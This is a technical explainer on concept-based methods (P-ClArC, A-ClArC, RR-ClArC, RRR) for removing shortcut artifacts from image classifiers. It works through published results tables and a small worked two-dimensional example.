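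The slight loss is easy to mistake for collateral damage. If a share $q$ of the test images, chosen at random, is poisoned, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{biased}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{biased}}$ are the clean and biased accuracies. As $q$ rises, accuracy changes in proportion to the difference between the two. A slight decline therefore means that the artifact still had a small effect after correction. Collateral damage would appear at $q = 0$, as a difference between the original and the corrected network on entirely clean images. For P-ClArC, Anders and colleagues show the accuracies only as a plot and give no figures, so the paper has no exact number for what the projection cost on clean digits.

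The A-ClArC results also come from a looser procedure than the formula. In hidden layers, Anders and colleagues mixed the concept vector into the activations 50:50 instead of setting the component along $v$ to a fixed value. The component still varies between images after mixing, so the head can still use some of that variation. The experiment supports the general idea of fine-tuning with the artifact added, but it doesn't test the exact map in the formula.

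Colour also suits the method unusually well, because the assumption of right angles is more plausible here than for most natural artifacts. The same digit can appear in any colour, so training does little to make a network encode colour and shape along overlapping directions.

### Skin lesions and faces

The paper's evidence is weaker for natural artifacts. One test used ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermoscopic images. Anders and colleagues compared the network's softmax outputs (class scores converted into probabilities that add up to 1) on training images before and after correction. They did not report accuracy after correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost on lesions without the artifact.

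A change in these probabilities does show that the correction reached the output. But with a linear head the formula already predicts it. For two classes $k$ and $l$, P-ClArC changes the difference between their scores by

$$\big[(w_k - w_l)\cdot v\big]\,(v\cdot z - v\cdot a).$$

If the artifact favoured class $k$ over class $l$, the score for class $k$ must fall relative to that for class $l$ on any image with more of the artifact than the reference value, whether or not the remaining features could identify the lesion. If the image belongs to class $k$, the drop may turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Using training images makes the result even harder to interpret, because the network had already been fitted to their labels.

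On Adience, a collection of face photographs labelled by age and gender, Anders and colleagues found that overall accuracy fell after correction. They give the size of the drop only through flip rates, which measure how often the correction changed a prediction, and don't report accuracy before and after. A flip changes accuracy only if it turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For example, if 3% of all predictions went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points, regardless of how many others changed from one wrong answer to another.

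The drop in accuracy on Adience could have two causes. Some photographs may have been classified correctly only because of the artifact, and any successful correction would lose those. Others may have depended on valid features that overlapped with $v$, which the correction would also have damaged. Overall accuracy combines the two effects, and separating them would take a clean test set. In later tests that used one, P-ClArC sometimes reduced accuracy far more than it had on coloured digits, where the loss was slight.

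## Four image datasets: penalising the gradient in a hidden layer

A-ClArC makes the artifact useless for telling classes apart during fine-tuning, but nothing in its loss forces the head to stop responding to the artifact. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at the AAAI conference in 2024, adds a penalty for that response. It adapts RRR by penalising the gradient in the hidden layer, along the artifact's direction, instead of the gradient at the pixels.

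### The penalty

For a network with one output, the penalty on an image $x$ is

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a g(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2 = S(x)^2 ,$$

the square of the sensitivity whose sign the TCAV score counts. Fine-tuning minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty. Because of the square, it makes no difference whether the artifact raises the score or lowers it.

A classifier with several classes has a score and a sensitivity $S_k(x)$ for each. Computing them one by one would take a separate backward pass through the head for every class, so the method first combines the scores with a vector $m$ that has one entry per class:

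$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a[\,m\cdot g(a(x))\,]\cdot v\big)^2 = \Big(\sum_k m_k S_k(x)\Big)^2 .$$

Setting $m$ to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest corrects only that class. A network can then learn to ignore timestamps when identifying fish but still use similar features to identify digital clocks.

To correct all classes, the obvious choice is to set every entry to 1, but opposite effects then cancel. If the artifact raises one score at a rate of 3 and lowers another at the same rate, the sum is zero and there is no penalty, although the artifact strongly favours one class over the other. Dreyer and colleagues therefore pick each entry at random from $-1$ and $1$, with a new draw for each image. In the example, half of the draws give a penalty of 36 and the other half give zero, for an average of 18, which is $3^2 + 3^2$. In general the cross terms average out, and

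$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k S_k\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_k S_k^2 ,$$

so every class counts in full for the price of one backward pass.

In theory, the version with all entries at 1 has a worse flaw. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a network can subtract the average score from each of them without changing any prediction. The scores then always add up to zero, and so do the sensitivities, so the penalty vanishes while the artifact has as much influence as before. This doesn't seem to happen much during fine-tuning, since random signs worked only slightly better than all ones on VGG-16. RRR's sum of log probabilities was a less reliable target than the scores. It raised clean accuracy on hand X-rays but failed to remove a timestamp's influence on ImageNet.

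With a linear head, $S(x) = w\cdot v$ for every image, so the penalty becomes $\lambda(w\cdot v)^2$, which is weight decay on one component of the weights. As $\lambda$ grows, the head loses its weight along $v$, as it does under P-ClArC. But RR-ClArC also trains the other weights, which P-ClArC leaves unchanged, so they can compensate for some of the loss. Suppose a valid feature lies along a unit vector $u$ with $u\cdot v = 0.6$. The part of $u$ perpendicular to $v$ has length 0.8, so the head can restore the feature's full effect by giving that part 1.25 times the original weight.

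The penalty is less strict for nonlinear heads. As with RRR, a small gradient doesn't rule out a response to larger changes, and a whole timestamp may be a large change along $v$.

As in A-ClArC, the feature extractor stays frozen because the network could otherwise encode the artifact along another direction, where using it isn't penalised. Dreyer and colleagues mention that developers could unfreeze the layers afterwards and train further on clean data.

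### Four artifacts and three networks

Three of the four artifacts were artificial, and each went into the training images of one class only.

- Bone Age is a collection of X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sorted into five age groups. In a fifth of the images from one group (92 to 137 months), every pixel value moved 30% of the way towards white.
- In ISIC 2019, the skin-lesion collection, 8% to 12.5% of the melanomas carried a text message in the lowest two or three bits of their pixel values. Overwriting three bits changes a value between 0 and 255 by at most 7, which is hardly visible.
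- In ImageNet, half of the photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, got a timestamp.
- In CelebA, the artifact was the shirt collar, which the photographs already contained.

The ImageNet case is partly artificial. To make the networks more sensitive to the timestamp, Dreyer and colleagues also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them as tench. Out of about 1.1 million training images, that is roughly 1,100 false labels, compared with some 570 stamped tench if the class is of average size. Under Anders and colleagues' distinction, this is partly a backdoor, because the false labels trained the networks to predict "tench" from the timestamp whatever else was in the picture.

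The experiment used three convolutional networks: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. After learning the artifact, each network was fine-tuned for ten epochs, either without a correction or with RRR, A-ClArC or RR-ClArC. P-ClArC needs no training, but for a fair comparison its network was also fine-tuned for ten epochs without a correction first. The direction $v$ was estimated only from images of the affected class, using a correlation-based method that Dreyer and colleagues had found much more accurate than the usual linear classifiers. RRR used exact masks for the timestamp, whole-image masks for brightness and hidden bits, and heatmaps of $v\cdot a(x)$ as approximate masks for the collars.

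The table gives the results for VGG-16, with clean accuracy first and biased accuracy second, in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Bone Age (brightness) | ISIC (hidden bits) | ImageNet (timestamp) | CelebA (collar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| RRR | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
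| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

### Where the input penalty helps

RRR did not change VGG-16's results on the brightened X-rays. The two rows are identical because the whole-image penalty that did best on the validation set, with $\lambda = 0.05$, was too weak to have any effect. The value chosen for the collars was 500,000.

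Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR is effective only for artifacts confined to one part of the image. The two extreme results fit this conclusion. Across the three networks, RRR raised biased accuracy by 8.4 to 17.3 points on the collars and by 0 to 5.3 points on brightness. The middle results fit less well, because the gains were similar for the hidden bits, which cover the whole image (4.3 to 7.9 points), and the timestamp, which covers only part of it (about 6 points).

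A likely reason is that the hidden bits change each pixel very slightly. A penalty on all input gradients makes a network less responsive to small changes of any kind, which is why Ross used it against attackers in 2018. It therefore gives some protection against hidden bits without targeting them specifically. It does little against brightening, which is a large change.

### What the projection destroys

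P-ClArC changed clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points in eight of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, but lowered it by at least 13 points in the other four. The worst case was EfficientNet on ISIC, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%.

Overlap between $v$ and valid features is one possible cause. Another is that the projection moved activations to a region where the head behaves differently. The sensitivities support this second explanation. Dreyer and colleagues report that the network's average $|S(x)|$ rose to more than 2.5 times its earlier value after P-ClArC. They must have measured it at the output of the inserted projection, because at the input it is zero by construction. A linear head has the same gradient everywhere, so the rise means that the head is nonlinear and responds much more steeply in the region where the projected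 activations lie.

The same projection worked well for VGG-16 on Bone Age, where biased accuracy rose from 49.8% to 77.4% and clean accuracy didn't fall. Since P-ClArC needs no training, a developer can try it and check the clean accuracy, where a collapse as large as those in these four cases would be obvious.

### How well RR-ClArC's lead holds up

The table in Dreyer and colleagues' paper doesn't fully support their claim that RR-ClArC beat all its competitors on the biased test sets in every experiment without significantly hurting clean accuracy.

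RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in eleven of the twelve combinations and tied with P-ClArC in the twelfth, VGG-16 on ImageNet. But in seven of the twelve, counting the tie, it led the runner-up by at most 2 points, and the standard errors of these accuracies range from 0.6 to 2.8 points. The other five leads, from 2.8 to 16.1 points, were all for brightness or hidden bits. The largest was for EfficientNet on Bone Age, 70.3% against 54.2% for A-ClArC. The experiments are therefore good evidence that RR-ClArC is better for artifacts spread over the whole image. For timestamps and collars, they show only that it was at least as good as the best alternative, which varied by case.

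Part of the lead may also come from tuning. The researchers could adjust the penalty strength for RR-ClArC and RRR on a validation set, but A-ClArC and P-ClArC had no such setting.

As for clean accuracy, VGG-16 lost at most 1.9 points, but the other networks lost more:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, no correction | Clean accuracy, RR-ClArC | Biased accuracy, no correction | Biased accuracy, RR-ClArC |
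|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Bone Age | 75.1% | 71.1% | 46.3% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 81.8% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 71.2% |
| EfficientNet, ISIC | 84.2% | 78.7% | 62.9% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet, CelebA | 96.6% | 92.0% | 58.3% | 77.6% |

The drops on ISIC are much larger than the standard errors, which are below 1 point. The drop on CelebA could be chance, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points. All four networks gained much more accuracy on biased images than they lost on clean ones. Whether the correction raises overall accuracy depends on how common the artifact is in use. For EfficientNet on ISIC, which gained 12.7 points and lost 5.5, more than about 30% of the images must carry the artifact.

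VGG-16 may have lost less partly because it has three fully connected layers above the cut, while the other two networks have little more than a single linear layer. A larger head has more capacity to learn a substitute for the artifact.

### Low sensitivity, remaining influence

In three of the twelve combinations, biased accuracy was still more than 10 points below clean accuracy after RR-ClArC. For VGG-16 on ISIC, the gap was 17.3 points. Yet the penalty had reduced the average $|S(x)|$ to about a thirtieth of its earlier value, as intended. Overwriting the lowest bits barely changes how a lesion looks, so lost information can't explain the gap. The hidden message must still have affected the output, either along directions that $v$ doesn't cover or because the head responds to steps along $v$ that are too large for the gradient to describe.

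For EfficientNet on CelebA, Dreyer and colleagues report an average sensitivity that rounds to zero after correction. But collars still received 21.3% of the relevance in the heatmaps, down from 26.1%, and accuracy on collar images was 14.4 points below accuracy on clean images. Some of that accuracy gap may arise because the collar images are a separate set of portraits and could be harder to classify.

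A low TCAV sensitivity after RR-ClArC is weak evidence of success because the training minimised the square of that quantity. The same problem arose in evaluating RRR with heatmaps.

### Choosing the penalty strength

As $\lambda$ increases, biased accuracy rises to a turning point and then falls. The artifact's share of the heatmaps is smallest near the turning point. Beyond it, the heatmaps for Bone Age and ISIC stop making sense.

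A simple model explains the rise. Let $c = w\cdot v$ be a linear head's weight on the artifact, and let $c_0$ be the value that ordinary training prefers. Near $c_0$, the classification loss grows roughly as $\tfrac12 h(c-c_0)^2$, where $h$ measures how much the head gains from using the artifact. Adding $\lambda c^2$ moves the minimum to

$$c = \frac{h}{h+2\lambda}\,c_0 .$$

Reducing the artifact's weight to a tenth requires $\lambda = 4.5h$, and reducing it to a hundredth requires a $\lambda$ about eleven times as large. The weight never reaches zero, and networks that benefit more from the artifact need a stronger penalty.

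The model doesn't explain the fall, however, because a higher $\lambda$ should make almost no difference once $c$ is close to zero. Dreyer and colleagues expect strong penalties to do harm when $v$ is inaccurate or overlaps with valid features, but in a linear head this harm would level off too. Two other mechanisms could keep accuracy falling. With a fixed learning rate, a very strong penalty makes each training step overshoot zero, so the weight oscillates instead of settling. A nonlinear head can also lower its gradient along $v$ by responding less to everything. Both would fit the finding that accuracy kept dropping with every further epoch at very high strengths. At moderately high strengths a single epoch was enough, while weak penalties needed more.

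No default value of $\lambda$ carries over from one network to another. The best values ranged from $10^8$ for VGG-16 on Bone Age to $5\times10^{11}$ for EfficientNet on the same images. These extreme-looking values depend on the scale of the activations. If all activations were ten times as large and the head compensated, the latent gradient would be a tenth as large and the penalty a hundredth as large, so $\lambda$ would have to be a hundred times higher for the same effect.

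### Training costs

For VGG-16, an epoch of fine-tuning took about 20% longer with RR-ClArC than with ordinary training, and about 73% longer with RRR. A-ClArC added almost no time. The RR-ClArC and RRR penalties both contain a gradient, which training has to differentiate again. For RRR this calculation runs through the whole network to the pixels, whereas for RR-ClArC it stops at the chosen hidden layer.

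Dreyer and colleagues measured an average increase of 20%, but the increase was 2% to 10% on three of the datasets and 67% on CelebA. The difference between the two penalties was much larger for EfficientNet. On ISIC, an epoch took 105 seconds without a correction, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with RRR.

Searching for $\lambda$ takes more compute than applying the penalty. For RR-ClArC, the researchers tried 22 values between 50 and $10^{12}$. At ten epochs each, the search took 220 epochs for one network and dataset, more than the original training took on Bone Age (100) or ISIC (150). A coarser search would probably be enough, because the effect changes gradually with $\lambda$. But ten epochs may be too few, since Delzer and Bender later fine-tuned until the results stopped improving, which took over 200 epochs in some cases.

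### The same methods on other medical data

Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with different artifacts in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, and the ranking changed. They added one artifact, a black circle around the skin lesion like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to a fifth of the melanomas. Biased accuracy was as follows:

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
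|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| RRR | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| P-ClArC | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| RR-ClArC | 64% | 76% | 31% |

RRR had exact masks here and clearly beat RR-ClArC on two of the three networks, but it lowered the transformer's clean accuracy by 4 points. P-ClArC again did great damage in one case, cutting VGG-16's clean accuracy from 85% to 42%.

The transformer gives the strongest reason for caution about the latent penalty. Its average sensitivity along $v$ fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but its biased accuracy rose by only 4 points. The circle was easy to detect in the layer, where a single direction separated images with and without it almost perfectly (AUC 0.97). Apparently the head could also use other directions to detect it. A stronger penalty on the same direction couldn't have helped, because there was no sensitivity left to remove.

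Projection reduced false positives the most on electrocardiograms. The artifact was a constant signal in the first second of one lead, inserted into half of the recordings that showed an enlarged left ventricle. When every test recording contained the artifact, the uncorrected network had a false positive rate of 43% for this condition. RRR reduced the rate to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, all without lowering accuracy on clean recordings.

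### Training the whole network with a latent penalty

Freezing the feature extractor keeps $v$ valid, but it also means that the network can't learn new features to replace the artifact. If all layers keep training, the concept directions go out of date and someone has to decide how often to recompute them. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested this with a related penalty. Theirs doesn't suppress an artifact. It draws the activations towards directions that stand for valid concepts, in the hope that the network will then have less use for artifacts:

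$$L(x) = 1 - \cos\big(a(x),\, \Pi a(x)\big),$$

where $\Pi a(x)$ is the part of the activation that lies within the span of the valid concept directions. The loss is zero when the whole activation lies there.

Corbetta and colleagues tuned the method on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, in which a ResNet-18 had to detect squares. All squares in the 300 training images had diagonal stripes, but none in the test images did. Recomputing the directions after every epoch kept them up to date but made training unstable. The best results came from computing them once, before training, and applying a strong penalty from the first epoch. They attribute the instability to each update changing the training objective. As a compromise, they suggest using a moving average of the directions, but they did not test this.

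Keeping $v$ fixed is not enough to let RR-ClArC do without frozen layers. If those layers can change, the network can lower the penalty on using $v$ by encoding the artifact in another direction. This differs from a penalty that draws activations towards a fixed set of directions, where the target stays the same even if the meaning of those directions drifts.

The method also had limited success at detecting damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The valid concept was microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. In training, artificial markers matched the diagnosis perfectly, and in the biased test set they were swapped between the classes. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, rose from 14.8% to 31.5% for ResNet-18, from 18.0% to 49.1% for InceptionV3 and from 43.7% to 65.7% for DenseNet-121. For the much larger ResNet-152,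 it rose only from 14.6% to 16.8%. Three of the four networks still did worse than guessing, and InceptionV3 also lost 13.4 points on images without markers.

These figures come from settings carried over from the coloured shapes. When Corbetta and colleagues tuned the penalty on retinal images that contained the same markers as the training set, the penalty barely improved robustness, because the best-scoring settings let the network exploit the markers. A developer who chooses $\lambda$ in RR-ClArC without validation images that break the correlation runs the same risk.

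## One small classifier corrected in different ways

When a correction lowers a large network's accuracy, it's hard to tell whether the correction removed a valid feature, shifted the activations to values the network handles poorly, or left some of the artifact's influence behind. The invented classifier below has only two latent activations, so readers can check every number by hand.

Clean examples scatter around (1, 0) for class 1 and (−1, 0) for class 0, and the classes are equally common. The head has weights $w = (1, 1)$ and no bias, and it predicts class 1 when the score is positive. The class means score 1 and −1, so the head classifies both correctly. The artifact, which occurs only with class 1 in training, lies along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. At strength 2 it adds (1.2, 1.6), which moves the class 0 mean to (0.2, 1.6). The score there is 1.8, so the head wrongly predicts class 1.

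The valid difference between the classes runs along (1, 0), which is not orthogonal to $v$. So even without the artifact, class 1 has a component of 0.6 along $v$, and class 0 has −0.6.

### Projecting with a fixed head

The head's weight along the artifact is $w\cdot v = 1.4$. P-ClArC removes it and leaves

$$w' = (1, 1) - 1.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12).$$

The artifact no longer affects the score, but the gap between the scores of the two class means has shrunk from 2 to 0.32. With so small a gap, the predictions depend heavily on the reference point. If it is the clean class 1 mean, the bias becomes $1.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. Class 1 keeps its score of 1, but the clean class 0 mean now scores 0.68, so the corrected head misclassifies an example that the original head classified correctly. The projection has moved this clean example to (−0.28, 0.96), adding 1.2 units of the artifact direction.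 Dreyer and colleagues point out that in real networks, too, P-ClArC can add the artifact direction to images with less of the artifact component than average.

With the origin as the reference point, the bias is zero and the class means score 0.16 and −0.16, so both are classified correctly. For both to stay correct, the reference component has to lie within about 0.11 of zero. The mean of all clean examples meets that condition only if each class makes up roughly 40% to 60% of them.

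In a similar two-dimensional example, Anders and colleagues used the clean mean of the artifact's class as the reference. This left clean scores unchanged, because their artifact direction was at right angles to the difference between the classes. The boundary was slightly too close to the artifact's class, and they suggested correcting this by including examples with the artifact in the mean. That correction makes things worse when the two directions overlap, as they do here. If half of the class 1 examples carry the artifact, the reference component rises from 0.6 to 1.6, and the score of the clean class 0 mean rises from 0.68 to 2.08.

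None of these problems arise without overlap. If $v$ were (0, 1), projection would give weights of (1, 0) without removing anything valid, so the clean class means would keep their scores of 1 and −1.

### Refitting the head

A strong latent-gradient penalty, as in RR-ClArC, also forces $w\cdot v$ to zero, but training can then adjust the rest of the head. It could produce $w = (1, -0.75)$ with no bias, which restores the scores of 1 and −1 whether or not the artifact is present. These weights are the projected ones multiplied by 6.25. With two activations, only one direction is perpendicular to $v$, so refitting can change only the bias and the scale of the weights. In a larger layer, refitting can also make more use of other features.

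Refitting doesn't recover everything. The class means are 1.6 apart at right angles to $v$, instead of 2, and larger weights can't make up for this because they amplify the noise as much as the difference. If the noise is equal in all directions, the classifier loses one fifth of the separation relative to the noise. If the noise is twice as large along $v$ as across it, the loss is only about 6%, because that direction was less useful to begin with. If it is half as large along $v$, the loss is about 45%.

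The following accuracies assume noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. In the biased test set, every example carries the artifact at strength 2.

| Head | Weights | Bias | Clean accuracy | Biased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 0 | 92.1% | 50.3% |
| Projection, clean class 1 mean as reference | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.84 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Projection, origin as reference | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
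| Refitted | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Best possible on clean examples | (1, 0) | 0 | 97.7% | 67.2% |

The refitted head's clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the original's, even though the correction removed valid information, because the original head's weight on the second activation only added noise on clean examples. A before-and-after comparison would not show that the refitted head is still 3.2 points below the best head for clean examples. Retraining the head on clean examples alone would not be enough, because even that best head is unsafe: the artifact also changes the first activation.

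The projection with the origin as reference makes the same predictions as the refitted head, so its small scores don't reduce its accuracy. The other projection failed because of its bias, and refitting the bias alone would have fixed it.

Projections other than P-ClArC's can also remove $v$. One slides each activation along $v$ until its second entry is zero, which turns $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(a_1 - 0.75a_2,\ 0)$. This leaves the clean class means unchanged, so the original head gives them scores of 1 and −1 without refitting. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that this advantage disappears once a linear head is refitted without a penalty on its weights. Any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions, provided the loss has a single minimum. The amount of linear information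 lost depends only on which directions are removed.

Holstege and colleagues note that the choice of projection still matters when the head stays fixed or when refitting includes weight decay. In the example, the head needs a sum of squared weights of 1.56 to produce scores of 1 and −1 after P-ClArC's projection, but only 1 after the sliding projection. The same weight decay therefore penalizes the head more after P-ClArC's projection.

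### Masking the inputs instead

Suppose the two numbers are pixel values and a developer uses RRR. If the artifact changes only the second pixel, the mask covers that pixel and the penalty pushes its weight to zero. The weights become (1, 0), so the artifact no longer affects the output and the classifier still uses all the evidence.

If the artifact adds (1.2, 1.6), it changes both pixels, so the mask covers both. The only linear classifier with no penalty is then (0, 0), which gives every image the same score. Masking only the second pixel gives (1, 0) again, which still wrongly assigns a score of 0.2 to the class 0 example with the artifact. The solution (1, −0.75) uses both pixels in a proportion that cancels the artifact, which a penalty on the direction $v$ allows but a penalty on each pixel separately doesn't.

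### A response that the gradient misses

A zero slope means that the artifact has no effect if the head is linear, but a nonlinear head can have a zero slope at every training example and still respond to the artifact.

Let $t$ be the amount of artifact, and let the head respond to it with

$$r(t) = 3\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1.5)],$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. The response is 0 up to $t = 0.5$, climbs to 3 at $t = 1.5$ and stays there. To leave entanglement out of it, take $v = (0, 1)$ and a head that computes $a_1 + r(a_2)$. Clean examples have $t = 0$ and examples with the artifact have $t = 2$. The slope is zero at both levels, but the scores differ by 3, so a class 0 example with the artifact scores 2 instead of −1.

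RR-ClArC's penalty is zero on all these examples, so it does nothing to remove the step. The classification loss doesn't remove it either, because in the training data the step only makes correct class 1 predictions more confident. The average $|S(x)|$ would also be zero, which would look like a perfect correction. Real activations scatter around the two levels, so some would land on the slope (about 16% with a standard deviation of 0.5), and the penalty would have some effect.

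A smoother head could not produce a step this high. If the slope is zero at $t = 0$ and $t = 2$ and can change by at most $L$ per unit of $t$, the scores at the two levels can differ by at most $L$. The class 0 mean stays on the correct side only if this difference is below 1. But general smoothing, for instance by weight decay, also limits how sharply the network can respond to valid features.

Projection removes the difference directly by setting $t$ to the same value for every example. With a reference of $t = 0$, class 0 scores −1 again. With a reference of $t = 1$, every score rises by 1.5, so class 0 scores 0.5. The head is also steepest there, which may explain why sensitivity rose in some networks after P-ClArC.

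A-ClArC moves class 0 examples to $t = 2$ during fine-tuning. This raises their cross-entropy loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so fine-tuning now changes the head. If every example moves to $t = 2$, lowering the bias by 3 reverses the increase and leaves the step unchanged. In their hidden-layer experiments, however, Anders and colleagues applied the shift at random, with a probability of 50%. The head then has to classify both classes correctly at both levels, and a new bias can achieve this only if the step also falls below 2.

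The random shift leaves part of the correlation in place. If half of the class 1 examples carry the artifact before the shift, 75% of class 1 ends up at $t = 2$, compared with 50% of class 0. A finite shift also tests only the levels it produces, so a head that responded at $t = 1$ but not at $t = 2$ would pass, even though a faint timestamp could still change its prediction.

### Finite changes to the input

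Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in RRR in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a small network on two-dimensional points whose vertical coordinate was irrelevant. The boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved a version of this for Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth random functions to data. Zero gradients at the training points ensure a small response to larger input changes only if the functions are very smooth.

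Ross and colleagues had considered simulating changes to the irrelevant inputs, but preferred gradients because each domain would need its own rules for such changes. Heo and colleagues returned to the idea with a simple rule that allows any change up to a size $\kappa$ in the masked pixels. They minimise

$$\sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big],$$

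where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\epsilon \odot m_n$ is a change restricted to the mask. The maximum is the loss on the worst such change. One version of the method, PGD-Ex, searches for this change in a series of gradient steps. Another, IBP-Ex, calculates bounds on how far the scores can move.

The comparison used four datasets with known artifacts. One is a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a panel that reveals the label fills half of each image, and the digit and panel swap sides at random. The others contain plant leaves with a background that reveals the class, the skin lesions with coloured patches, and everyday photographs whose irrelevant regions are marked. On the photographs, which the table leaves out, RRR lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, and PGD-Ex only to 93.8%. For leaves and lesions, the table gives accuracy in the worst group. The groups are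 the two classes for leaves, and the combinations of class and patch for lesions.

| Training | Decoy MNIST, average | Leaves, worst group | Lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR together | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Finite changes did better than RRR on leaves and lesions but slightly worse on the digits. RRR's only problem therefore can't be that the gradient is local, and finite changes can't be a complete answer. Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients on the digit images to see why the combination worked so well. The median gradient on the panel was 0.0023 with RRR and 6.7 with IBP-Ex, but relative to the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with RRR and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. RRR had made the network less responsive to everything, including the digit, while IBP-Ex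 had kept the response to the digit but hadn't fully suppressed the response to the panel.

Finite changes become less effective as the number of masked pixels grows. Heo and colleagues show this for linear regression with random changes, where $D$ irrelevant inputs each reveal the answer and one relevant input has noise of variance $1/K$. The relevant input gets a weight of $K/(K + D)$. For $K = 10$, this weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant input to 0.10 with 90, because random changes to many inputs largely cancel out.

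RRR's smoothing can also reduce accuracy on some lesions. It raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining RRR with PGD-Ex gave 69.6% and 70.4%, respectively. In a hidden layer, the corresponding combination would be A-ClArC's finite shift with RR-ClArC's gradient penalty. Dreyer and colleagues tested these two only separately, so their results don't show whether combining them would bring a similar gain.

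## How the estimated direction decides what is removed

The invented classifier had a known artifact direction. In a real network, developers have to estimate $v$ from examples, and the usual estimate can point in a very different direction from the change the artifact causes. The correction then leaves part of the artifact in place and suppresses something else.

### Why the best separator points elsewhere

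Kim and colleagues used the weights of a linear classifier as the concept direction. Training optimizes such a classifier only to separate two groups of activations, and cancelling noise can improve that separation.

Suppose an artifact adds 1 to the first of two activations and doesn't affect the second. The contrast of the photograph changes both activations by the same amount $n$, so clean images are at $(n, n)$ and images with the artifact are at $(1+n, n)$. If contrast varies a lot, the first activation alone is a poor guide to whether the artifact is present, but subtracting the second from the first identifies it perfectly, because the result is 0 for every clean image and 1 for every image with the artifact. The best classifier therefore has weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, where the second weight only subtracts the contrast. Adding the artifact, however, moves an image along $(1,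 0)$. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71, on a scale where 1 means they agree and 0 means they are at right angles.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse a general version of this example for logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), the classifiers that researchers most often use to estimate $v$. If the shared noise has variance 1 along the diagonal and each activation also has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the separating direction with the least noise is

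$$\Big(1,\; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\Big).$$

Without independent noise this is $(1,-1)$, as above. As the independent noise grows, subtracting the shared part helps less, so it approaches $(1, 0)$.

Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the mean activations with and without the artifact, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within the two groups. A least-squares classifier with no penalty on its weights has $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(z^+ - z^-)$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the weights away from directions in which the activations vary for reasons other than the artifact. Much of that variation comes from lesion shape, skin tone and everything else that the layer encodes, so it isn't noise in the ordinary sense.

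The scale of the activations also affects the estimated direction. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the artifact's effect on it does too, but an unpenalised logistic regression gives that activation only a thousandth of its original weight. Pahde and colleagues note that rescaling the activations before training would fix this, but that researchers usually skip this step.

### The pattern direction

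The alternative is to predict each activation from the artifact label instead of predicting the label from all the activations. With $t = 1$ for images with the artifact and $t = 0$ for clean ones, this gives the pattern direction, which Dreyer and colleagues call the signal direction:

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = z^+ - z^-, \qquad v = \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The direction $p$ is the difference between the two mean activations. In the example, contrast is unrelated to the artifact, so it averages out and $p = (1, 0)$. Computing $p$ requires no tuning of a penalty strength, and rescaling an activation rescales its entry in $p$ by the same factor.

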